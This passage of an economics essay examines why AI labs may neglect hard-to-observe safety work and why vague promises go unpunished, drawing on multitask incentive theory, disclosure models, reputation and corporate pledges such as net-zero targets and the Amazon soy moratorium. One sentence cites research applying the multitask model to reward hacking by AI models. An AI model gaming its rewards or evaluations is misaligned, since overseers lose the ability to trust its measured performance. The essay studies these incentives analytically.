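| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A team that has to publish its test results may run the tests more carefully and find a flaw it would otherwise have missed. But a security engineer who spends a week preparing a public report can't spend that week reading access logs.

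If the two kinds of work compete, hidden work can decline when outsiders get better at measuring visible work. Suppose a new index scores labs' safety publications much more precisely. Under the formula for a single task, the reward should be stronger because the measure is less noisy. Investors and journalists give the index more weight, b rises, and the lab moves people away from hidden work. In the worked case, the public gets 0.4 more visible work and 0.2 less hidden work, so it loses only if it values a unit of hidden work more than twice as much as a unit of visible work. This may be true of securing model weights, since a developer cannot take back a stolen copy.

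Holmström and Milgrom show that it is sometimes best not to reward measurable work. They note that home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder working for such a bonus might skimp on helpful advice and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily write into a contract. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. In the model, flat pay is best when the hidden work is essential and both kinds of work draw on the same attention. This corresponds to k = 1 in the worked case, where even a tiny reward for visible work leads the lab to put all its effort there.

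The same reasoning makes it harder to say whether the end of OpenAI's promise to publish was a loss. If outsiders rewarded papers strongly, those rewards might have drawn researchers away from less visible safety work, and ending them could have brought some researchers back. But that would happen only if no other visible task replaced publishing. A lab that promises benefit can still point to visible results, such as the hundreds of millions of users OpenAI cited in 2024, and investors probably care more about users than they did about papers.

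Some of the clearest real cases come from outside AI. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' sales performance daily, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. At the oil company BP, the exploration arm was under pressure to be more aggressive, and Holmström thinks this probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Successful exploration is easy to measure, whereas a slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry little risk. BP is the closer parallel to an AI lab because the neglected work was safety, but it is weaker evidence because the spill had many possible causes. In both cases the pressure came from inside the company and was probably stronger than any the general public can apply to a lab.

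Economists and computer scientists have begun to apply the multitask model to AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the behaviour of AI models. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues apply it to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They treat the benchmark's designer as the principal, the lab as the agent and the score as the reward. In their simplest case, the best weight for a test question is the formula above multiplied by the question's value to society.

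Haupt and colleagues then examined a widely used set of test questions, using the preferences of 1,500 workers as a rough measure of social value. The questions rarely drew on the kinds of work that workers wanted AI to improve. Performance on about half of them would improve most efficiently through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and on only 14% through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Haupt and colleagues infer that a plain average of the scores would steer labs toward the questions that fine-tuning improves. They estimated this from small research models, so it is evidence of what the average would reward, but they did not observe any lab responding to that incentive.

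### Non-profit status as a protection for hidden quality

Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage work that is hard to observe either by rewarding it directly, even with a poor measure, or by weakening the reward for whatever competes with it. Non-profit status is an example of the second method, because it weakens the reward for making money.

Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that non-profits arise where ordinary contracts fail to protect the people who pay. For Hansmann, the defining feature of a non-profit is that it may not distribute profits to the people who control it. If the manager of a nursing home saves money by sedating patients instead of hiring more nurses, the family that pays the bill may never know. A manager at a non-profit has less reason to do this because the manager cannot keep the savings.

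Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) model this argument in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder sells a service at an agreed price and then chooses its quality. The customer may observe poor quality but cannot prove it to a court, so quality is not verifiable. Every dollar the founder saves on quality becomes profit. But lowering quality also causes the founder a non-monetary loss, either because the founder cares about customers or because the firm's reputation suffers. Let *a* be this loss per unit of quality.

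A for-profit founder improves quality until the next unit costs a, the dollar value the founder places on that unit. A non-profit founder can spend the savings only on perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, and values a dollar of perks at d, which is less than a dollar. Saving money is therefore less attractive, so this founder improves quality until the next unit costs a/d. Suppose that a = 0.4, d = 0.5, and the cost of the next unit equals the level of quality already reached. The for-profit founder then chooses quality of 0.4 and the non-profit founder chooses 0.8. Removing the limit on profits raises d to 1, and the non-profit founder's choice falls from 0.8 to 0.4 even though the founder cares about quality as much as before.

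A founder who doesn't care about quality will choose the lowest quality whether the firm is non-profit or for-profit, so non-profit status can only strengthen a concern for quality that the founder already has. A cap on profits protects quality less than a ban does, because the owners keep every dollar of profit until they reach the cap.

The argument also applies to employees and donors. Donors are especially exposed because they can't take their money back or switch to a competitor. When OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would not need to generate a financial return, people who gave it money or took a lower salary had some reason to believe that nobody would later turn their contributions into private profit.

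This assurance is worth little if the founder can collect money as a non-profit and then convert the organisation into a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricted the use of profits after a conversion, though they acknowledged some abuses. Their model also implies that non-profit status becomes less attractive as potential profits grow. Founders of a small research lab give up very little by forgoing its profits. If the lab later looks likely to build AGI, keeping the same promise could cost them a fortune, and the public would have much more to lose if they broke it.

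The evidence that non-profits behave better is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier work that found for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, but also hospital studies that had trouble finding any difference in quality. They suggest that quality too hard to prove in court may also be too hard for researchers to measure. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute.

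Legal scholars have also disputed the theory. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to the usual comparison between what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts part of Hansmann's argument for donors but rejects it for customers. Glaeser observes in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms* that non-profit boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation, and that many non-profits come to resemble workers' cooperatives. A lab could likewise forgo profit and spend the money on large salaries and whatever research its staff enjoyed.

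### How well the theory fits an AI lab

The public has no contract with an AI lab, so nobody sets b or pays the lab for bearing risk, and the formula can't predict how strongly the public will reward a promise. A large company may also not be very averse to risk, but Holmström and Milgrom point out that their argument does not need risk aversion, because the same difficulty arises when the principal cannot observe the value of the work well enough to pay for it.

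Even without a contract, the lab's side of the multitask model holds if visible work brings the lab rewards that hidden work does not and the two compete for resources. These rewards can include sales, investment, press coverage, job applications and a good reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, also without relying on a contract, that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

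A lab also answers to several parties, which makes one of the theory's remedies much harder to use. An employer who worries that employees will neglect hidden work can switch everyone to a fixed wage. Journalists can stop praising papers, but they can't control what customers and investors reward. If customers supply 0.2 of the 0.3 reward in the worked case and journalists supply 0.1, hidden work rises only from 0.2 to about 0.27 when journalists stop their praise. Rivals add to the pressure, since a lab that delays a launch for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

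Some of these parties do pay for hidden safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. An agency damages its reputation if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, so it will pay more for a safer model. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it suffers none of the harm. However, the provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't reflect the full value of the improvement. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this one but not catastrophic risks, whose victims may have no dealings with the provider or its customers.

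Many people at AI labs care about the mission, and the multitask model allows for this. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any incentive pay, as a teacher may encourage curiosity when no test measures it. In the worked case, m represents this concern. If m rises from 0.6 to 0.9, hidden work is 0.6 with no outside reward and 0.4 when b = 0.3. If m is 0.3, the same reward reduces hidden work from 0.2 to zero. The reward removes 0.2 in both cases, so a more committed staff does more hidden work but loses just as much of it to the reward. Sincere people can also be swayed by a precise target, as distorted risk assessments at Anthropic suggest.

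Staff do not always decide what their lab studies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop labs from thoroughly investigating or publicising problems that could hurt their products. A researcher who wants to examine such a problem needs a manager to approve the time and computing power.

The theory predicts which way effort will move much better than it predicts how far. In early 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields. Tsoy's model and the benchmark study by Haupt and colleagues have since made the reasoning more specific to AI, but neither measures how labs divide their staff between visible and hidden work.

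Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong rewards only for the first. This carries over to a lab because the lab can do it without a contract with the public. A lab could give its security checks to a team whose pay and promotion do not depend on launches or papers. If the team also had its own staff and computing power, k would fall toward zero, and rewards for visible work would no longer draw effort away from the checks. An auditor who could not judge the quality of the checks could still verify the team's budget and whom it reports to.

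## Why vague promises and silence go unpunished

A lab that neglects its hidden work can still announce that it takes the work seriously, or say nothing. Outsiders could ignore the announcement and assume the worst about the silence. Economists have studied when people should react this way and why they often don't.

### What people can believe when words cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker risks nothing by making it and nobody can check it. "We care deeply about safety" comes close. Most company statements carry some risk, since a false one can upset staff or lead to a lawsuit, but a vague one carries less because it is hard to prove false.

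Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing, such as a passenger telling a taxi driver where she lives, but it conveys nothing useful between people with directly opposed interests, such as two poker players. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Thomas Schelling with noting this contrast in 1960. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) later modelled the cases in between, with a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. A developer and the public are usually in this middle position. Neither wants a disaster, but the developer would like people to trust its products somewhat more than they should.

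Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while everyone else considers each value equally likely. The public wants its trust in the model to match the model's safety score, but the developer wants that trust to be 10 points higher. If the public believed exact figures, a developer whose model scored 60 would report 70, so the public can't believe them.

The public can still believe a less precise claim. Suppose the developer says either "this model needs caution" or "this model is safe", and everyone takes the dividing line to be 30. The public gives the model a trust of 15 after the first message, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and 65 after the second, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. A developer whose model deserves exactly 30 would like a trust of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either message suits it equally well. Below 30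 a developer does better with the first message, and above 30 with the second. No developer has a reason to lie, but "safe" now covers everything from a rather dangerous model to a perfect one.

The number of messages that people can believe depends on how far interests differ.

| Extra trust the developer wants | Most messages the public can tell apart and believe |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
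| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the message conveys nothing |

Sobel and Crawford show that, in general, the sender reports only which range the truth lies in. The receiver does better when the two parties' interests are closer, provided they settle on the most informative set of messages available. Vague language is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith. The developer in the example never lies, and nobody would believe a more exact claim from it. But its announcement deserves little credit, because it rules out only the bottom 30 points of the scale.

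### Why silence ought to be damning

A developer can do better than cheap talk if it has evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper, distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Those models predict much better outcomes.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not label it falsely. If the seller writes "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty.

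The same reasoning applies to a group of firms whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, all of which can prove their quality for free. If every firm stays silent, outsiders assume each is average, at 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by publishing its proof. The firms that remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, which brings the average of the rest down to 12.5. After seven rounds, outsiders know that only firms below 1 are still silent.

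In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a buyer treats a salesman with "extreme skepticism", assuming he withholds only unfavourable information. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer ran 40 comparable safety tests and its system card reports ten, with a lowest score of 70. A reader who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume that none of the other 30 scored above 70.

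If developers and the public behaved like this, a law against lying would be enough, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. But the argument covers only claims that a third party can easily check. Grossman mentions two that fail this condition: a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a seller's claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A promise that AI will benefit everyone fails it too. Nobody has defined a figure that would show whether a developer has kept this promise, so when the developer reports nothing, outsiders don't know what is missing and have no reason to think badly of the company.

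Sellers can sometimes solve this problem with a guarantee. A driver can't judge how well a factory built a car, but can tell when it breaks down. Grossman shows that if a seller offers less than a full warranty against breakdown, buyers should suspect the car. His argument requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the car's quality. A developer that declines to guarantee lower unemployment reveals nothing about its quality, because unemployment also depends on thousands of other organisations.

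### Why silence is often safe

A company may stay silent even when it could make a clear, checkable claim. Milgrom acknowledged that his result relies on buyers being able to confirm the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a way to drop this assumption but did not pursue it. Four years later, *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without harming the business. One explanation is that shareholders often can't tell whether a manager has anything to disclose.

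Suppose there are 200 firms, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half have proof of their quality, but outsiders can't tell which half. The 100 firms without proof have an average quality of 50 and have to stay silent. A weak firm that has proof can now stay silent too and pass for one of them.

A firm that can prove its quality will stay silent if outsiders value silent firms above that quality. The cutoff is about 41, and the 41 firms with proof below it have an average quality of about 21. Together with the 100 firms without proof, which average 50, they make a silent group of 141 with an average of about 41. A firm of quality 5 can therefore be valued at 41 by staying silent. The firms without proof are undervalued as a result, since outsiders also value them at 41 although they are worth 50 on average.

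If a share *u* of firms lacks proof, the cutoff is 100·√u / (1 + √u). Because of the square root, a small excuse goes a long way:

- If 1% of firms lack proof, every firm below 9 can stay silent.
- If 10% lack it, every firm below 24 can.
- If 90% lack it, every firm below 49 can.

AI developers have several excuses for not publishing evidence. A company may not have run a test, or it may have good evidence that it can't safely publish, such as logs of who opened its model weights. A careful developer and a careless one may therefore both publish nothing.

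In the example, firms lack proof by chance, but a developer can also lack it because it chose not to run a test whose result it feared. Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of silence about a cheap, standard test than of silence about security logs. Any competent developer could have run the test, and publishing the result would usually reveal little sensitive information.

Somebody must also reward the firms that disclose. In Grossman's market, buyers pay more for a fuller box. If an AI company's customers don't ask how well it guards its weights, the company with the best security gains little by proving it, and rivals with weaker security feel no pressure to do the same.

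People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), laboratory participants played a game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they received repeated feedback.

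A little of this trust can protect many firms. Suppose again that all the firms have proof, but half of their readers assume that a silent firm is as good as the average firm, and the other half correctly work out the average quality of the silent firms. Every firm below 33 can then gain by staying silent. If only a fifth of readers assume that silent firms are average, every firm below 17 can still gain.

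The finding about feedback is the most relevant to AI. An experimenter can show players after each round what a silent sender was hiding, but someone who notices that a system card omits a risk may wait years to learn why, or never learn. Analysts who read dozens of these documents have more chances to learn, but they are a small part of the audience for a company's promises. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how these analysts would judge an omission.

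### When reputation keeps a promise

Outsiders who can't take a developer to court can still stop trusting it. Companies have long relied on this kind of trust with their own staff. *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (Bull, 1987) shows how an employer's reputation inside the firm can support an agreement that no court enforces.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) models how large a bonus an employer will pay when only its reputation holds it to the promise. The employer promises a bonus for being cooperative, innovative and dependable. No court could measure these qualities, so the employer could falsely claim that a good worker had done badly and keep the money. If it does, the worker never trusts it again. The employer therefore pays only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the future profits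 that depend on trust.

The worker in this model always knows whether the employer cheated. The public often doesn't know whether an AI developer did, so the condition needs a chance of detection, *p*. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking its promise, *V* what the trust of outsiders is worth to it each year, and *d* the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If outsiders catch the developer, it loses V next year, which is worth d·V today, then d²·V for the year after, and so on. These losses add up to V·d/(1 − d). The developer keeps its promise for the sake of its reputation if

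G ≤ p·V·d/(1 − d)

If V = 10 and d = 0.9, trust is worth 90 in total. A developer that could gain 30 by breaking its promise will keep it if the chance of detection is at least one third. If d = 0.6, trust is worth only 15, and the developer will break its promise even if it is certain to be caught. The table shows the lowest chance of detection at which a developer will keep its promise when V = 10.

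| Weight on the future (d) | Total value of trust | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 | Gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 25% | 75% | Never enough |
| 0.6 | 15 | 67% | Never enough | Never enough |

Hidden conduct lowers p. If outsiders have a 10% chance of learning that a developer skipped its security checks, a patient developer with d = 0.9 expects to lose only 9, so concern for its reputation will not stop it from skipping checks that cost more than 9. An unclear standard also lowers p, because outsiders must agree that what they found was a breach. If there is a 50% chance that the facts become public, and then a 50% chance that critics persuade people the company broke its word, p is only 25%, which is too low to deter a breach that gains the company 30.

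A race between developers changes other parts of the condition. It raises G, since skipping three months of testing gains a company far more when it has a close rival. It can also lower d, because, as Baker and colleagues note, a chance of the relationship ending has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a developer with d = 0.9 comes to believe that each year there is a one-in-three chance of a rival winning the race for good, after which the developer's reputation would be worthless. Its weight on the future falls to two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, which moves it from the top row of the table to the bottom without any change in its management.

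This is a particular problem for promises that fall due late in a race. In the last period of the employment model, the employer has no future trust to protect and doesn't pay the bonus. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safer project, for example, falls due only when that project is close to building AGI. By then, a company might have more to gain than ever from continuing to compete, and little time left to suffer the consequences. OpenAI's leaders might still honour the pledge because they believe in it, but concern for the company's reputation would give them little extra reason to.

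The condition also overstates how well reputation deters, because it assumes that lost trust never returns. If customers forgive the developer after three years, then at d = 0.9 it loses about 24 (9 + 8.1 + 7.3), so even certain detection won't deter it when it stands to gain 30.

Staff may be better than the public at holding a company to its promises, because they see much more of what it does. Suppose their trust is worth only 4 a year, in easier recruitment and fewer resignations, but they always notice a broken promise. At d = 0.9 the company would lose 36 by breaking one, which is enough to deter a breach that would gain it 30. Staff are a weaker check if they own shares and so gain from the breach, or if the company tells only a few people what it is doing.

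### When vagueness is a defence and when it is an excuse

There is also a serious case for vagueness. Nobody can write a promise that covers every situation, as Hart's example of the coal contract shows.

Precise terms can also reward the wrong thing, as the multitask problem shows. Baker and colleagues describe how the American retailer Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid its workers partly by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. No court could have enforced the promise of that bonus, but the company did very well with it for decades.

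Bernheim and Whinston argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) that when a contract has to leave out some conduct because a court couldn't verify it, it is often best to leave out other conduct that a court could verify. Suppose a hospital buys an AI service and can tell whether the supplier's support staff are helpful, but couldn't prove it to a judge. If the contract fixes how much the hospital must buy for five years, the supplier gets the same money even if its support is poor. If the contract leaves the amount open, the hospital can buy less when the support gets worse. The amount would be easy to specify, but fixing it would take away the hospital's best means of responding to poor support.

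Formal terms can also weaken trust by reducing the harm of losing it. Baker and colleagues show that an employer with a good enough formal contract to fall back on will break any informal promise. Similarly, suppose a law guaranteed so much about a developer's conduct that a developer caught breaking its word would still keep 6 of the 10 a year that trust had brought it. It would then have only 4 a year to lose, and at d = 0.9 the chance of detection needed to deter it from breaking its word for a gain of 30 would rise from 33% to 83%. But if a business could not survive on formal terms alone, improving them makes the relationship more valuable and so strengthens the informal promise.

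These are good reasons for a developer to leave some promises open, but they hold only if the people it might let down can respond. Lincoln's workers knew what bonus they received and could work less hard if it seemed unfair. The hospital could see how good the support was and could withhold money. When a developer makes a vague promise to the public, it usually keeps all the discretion. The public can't see most of what the developer does and has little to withhold.

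The defence therefore applies best to facts that nobody could have known and to dealings with well-informed partners. A developer can't say exactly how it will respond to a danger that no model has yet posed. A developer and an outside testing group may also be wise to leave open which questions the testers can ask. The testers will notice if the developer becomes evasive, and they can refuse to endorse the results.

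Even when a developer can't specify what it will do, it can usually specify who will decide. Hart's work on incomplete contracts emphasises the right to decide in situations the contract does not cover. OpenAI could not give a figure for every risk it promises to have "sufficiently minimized" before deployment, but it could name the people who make that judgement, let someone outside the company challenge it, and publish the reasons for it.

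Uncertainty about the future does not justify a vague promise when the developer could have supplied the missing detail all along. When OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it published "most" of its research, it could have added an annual count of the projects it had kept private, without describing any of them. It could also have said, at any time in the eight years since, whose forecast would determine whether a rival was close to AGI, without knowing which rival that might be.

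## What happened to vague pledges by companies outside AI

Companies in older industries have made promises as broad as OpenAI's promise of benefit and as narrow as a deadline for publishing a model's weights, and researchers have had years to study the results. In 2019 the heads of America's largest companies promised to serve everyone their businesses affect, which outsiders could hardly check. Many companies have promised to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to net zero, and outsiders could check parts of those pledges. In 2006 soy traders promised not to buy crops grown on newly cleared Amazon land, and outsiders could check most of that promise with satellites.

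### The Business Roundtable's promise to serve everyone

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, had held since 1997 that the "paramount duty" of directors was to stockholders. On 19 August 2019 it published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, in which 181 chief executives declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". They meant customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

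This promise sets an unclear standard. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, point out that the signatories promised to pay employees "fairly" and to treat suppliers "fairly and ethically" but gave no details. The Roundtable also said that the interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable in the long term". On that view, a company that closed a factory to raise its dividend could say it was serving the workers too.

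The legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita looked for signs that the signatories expected to change anything. Boards normally approve major changes of strategy, so the scholars contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Most companies did not reply, but they had little reason to hide a board vote, since it would have made their commitment look more serious.

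Joshua Bolten, the Business Roundtable's president, replied that most of the signatories thought they already ran their companies this way, "so why would they need to get board approval?" The Roundtable gives a similar account on its website and adds that the chief executives also signed to challenge themselves to do more. This explains the missing board votes, but it also implies that the promise required little change.

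In a second study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from the 128 signatories that were listed American companies, covering the two years after the Statement. In that time, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, which tell directors what to pursue. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that commits directors to shareholders alone. Apple updated its guidelines on the Statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

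Shareholders also submitted more than forty proposals asking signatories how they would implement the Statement. The 26 companies that received these proposals opposed all of them, and most replied that signing did not require any changes. Signatories commonly paid directors partly in shares, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that tied directors' pay to how employees or other stakeholders fared.

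A company can treat its workers better without amending a guideline, so its conduct is a fairer test than its documents. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed firms, giving more weight to those most like the signatories in size, profitability, growth and other financial respects. It counted violations of federal law in 2018 and 2020, using a database of penalties above $5,000.

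| Type of violation | How much likelier signatories were to have one in a given year |
|---|---|
| Any federal law | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour law | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental law | 10.8 percentage points |

The gap did not narrow measurably after the signing. Federal law keeps fines for these violations low, so they are a poor measure of the harm involved. The median fine for a breach of workplace safety rules is under $10,000. Large companies have more sites for inspectors to visit, but the results held when Raghunandan and Rajgopal matched firms by number of employees instead of market value. A single year, especially a pandemic year, is a short time to reform a large company. The researchers got the same result when they compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021, but they acknowledge that improvement could still come later.

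Dammann and Lawrence (2024) defend the Statement in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They argue that chief executives credibly show investors what they believe by signing it, and that it was never meant to create duties. Signing is riskier for executives who don't share the Statement's values than for those who do, because insincere signers are more likely to act against those values later and be shamed for it.

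Their evidence is that signatories had higher ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Signatories' scores for treatment of employees and communities also improved in later years, and signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ESG scores among signatories, but they give the scores little weight. They had found in earlier work that the scores reflect how much a company chooses to disclose and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. If they are right, companies can earn a good score through the visible work of reporting while neglecting the work they report on, which is the multitask problem again. This objection doesn't apply to the Russian evidence, because anyone could see which companies left. But the difference was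 slight, and nobody reading the Statement in 2019 could have guessed that Russia would become a test of it.

The violation records seem to deserve the most weight, because government agencies compile them and the Statement mentions both employees and the environment. They show no sign that signing changed what companies did. But the signatories never said what would count as breaking their promise, so researchers had to choose all these tests themselves, and a company that fails one can always say it meant something else.

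### The parts of a net-zero pledge that outsiders can count

A company reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits, or pays someone else to remove it. Although zero is an exact number, a pledge to reach it can commit a company to almost as little as a promise to treat suppliers fairly. How much it commits the company to depends largely on whether it specifies a base year, the share of emissions covered, and an interim target.

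The base year is the starting point for measuring emissions cuts. Suppose a company emitted 120 units in 2015, emits 100 now, and promises a 40% cut by 2035. It has to reach 72 units if it measures from 2015, or 60 if it measures from now. Either target can be checked, but a company that doesn't name its base year can choose the easier one later.

The share of emissions a pledge covers can matter even more. Companies distinguish between emissions from their own sites and vehicles (scope 1), from the energy they buy (scope 2), and from the rest of their supply chain, including customers who use their products (scope 3). Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers who burn its fuel. If 90 of every 100 units an oil company is responsible for are scope 3, and its pledge covers only the other ten, it can keep the pledge and still be responsible for those 90.

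If a company promises only to reach net zero by 2050, nobody can show for decades that it has failed, and by then most of the executives who made the promise will have retired. An interim target, such as cutting emissions to 72 units by 2035, lets outsiders see much sooner whether the company is on course.

Offsets are much harder to count. A company buys an offset by paying for an emissions cut elsewhere, for example by protecting a forest, and subtracts that cut from its own emissions. For a forest, the size of the cut depends on how many trees people would have felled without the money, which nobody can observe. In a 2023 study in *Science*, West and colleagues compared 26 forest projects in six countries with similar unprotected areas and found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Two companies can therefore report the same net emissions even when only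 one of them has cut anything.

Even the countable parts of a pledge depend on what the company reports. Raghunandan and Rajgopal note that only about 20% of the American firms in Trucost, a leading emissions database, disclose their own figures. Trucost estimates the rest. Disclosure is much more common among the largest firms.

Companies with precise targets have a mixed record. Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets fell due in 2020. These were ordinary reduction targets, but they had the measurable parts of a good net-zero pledge. About 60% of the companies met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% dropped them from their reports without giving an outcome. The pandemic reduced emissions that year, so some companies may have met their targets without much effort.

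The press reported only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors. Yet the companies had received better press coverage and environmental scores when they announced the targets. Anyone could have compared the promised figures with the reported ones, but hardly anyone did, so what reputation theory calls the chance of detection was low.

An outside monitor that sets deadlines can make such lapses more conspicuous. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that assesses companies' climate targets and publishes a list of them, gives companies two years to submit a target after they promise to set one. In March 2024 it marked the commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because they had missed the deadline, and the press noticed that Microsoft and Unilever were among them. Journalists could report the missed deadlines without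 analysing any company's emissions, though missing the deadline did not mean that a company's emissions had risen, and Microsoft still had an approved near-term target.

Companies can also withdraw openly. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group convened by the United Nations, promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. The largest American banks gave up that promise when they left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, about 25 years before anyone could have judged whether they had kept it. The alliance ceased operations in October 2025.

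### The Amazon soy moratorium

Soy traders made a much narrower promise. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, cites research finding that nearly 30% of the expansion of Brazilian soy between 2004 and 2006 came from clearing Amazon forest. Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) report in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* that a Greenpeace campaign nearly triggered a boycott by large buyers, especially in Europe. In 2006 the traders' association, Abiove, responded by agreeing on a moratorium with environmental groups. Abiove's members would not buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, which became July 2008.

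This promise is clear enough to test field by field. The traders may not buy soy from a field that was still forest in July 2008. Brazil's space research institute publishes yearly maps of Amazon clearing based on satellite images, and soy fields can also be identified by satellite. Satellites can't show who bought the harvest, so the traders also audited their suppliers. A working group of traders and environmental organisations ran the monitoring, with support from the environment ministry, so campaigners didn't have to rely on the traders' own claims.

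Deforestation fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities that the working group monitored, while the area of soy in the Amazon grew by 344%, as Gonçalves (2026) reports in *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia*. But the fall can't be attributed entirely to the moratorium, because the Brazilian government was also strengthening its enforcement early in this period.

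Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the moratorium's effect from that of better policing. They compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, before and after the moratorium began. Better policing should have protected both kinds of Amazon land, whereas the moratorium should mainly have protected land where soy could grow. They concluded that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of clearing in its first decade, give or take 9,000. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, puts the reduction in at-risk areas over that decade at 35%. Heilmayr and colleagues also found that the moratorium depended on the government's deforestation monitoring and its register of rural properties.

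Critics point out that a narrow promise can move the damage elsewhere. The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, where farmers could still clear native vegetation for soy and sell to the same traders. Even inside the Amazon, a farmer could plant soy on old pasture and clear new forest for the cattle. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (Villoria et al., 2022) uses an economic model to estimate that clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancels 43% to 50% of the forest that such policies save. By that estimate, the traders' promise still had a substantial net benefit, but only about half of what satellite images of the protected area suggest.

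The campaign group Mighty Earth calculates in its *New Analysis* that soy expanded more than three times as fast in the Amazon biome from 2021 to 2023 as it had from 2008 to 2020. Expansion does not in itself breach the moratorium, because farmers could use millions of hectares cleared before 2008, but it puts more pressure on the forest as that land runs out.

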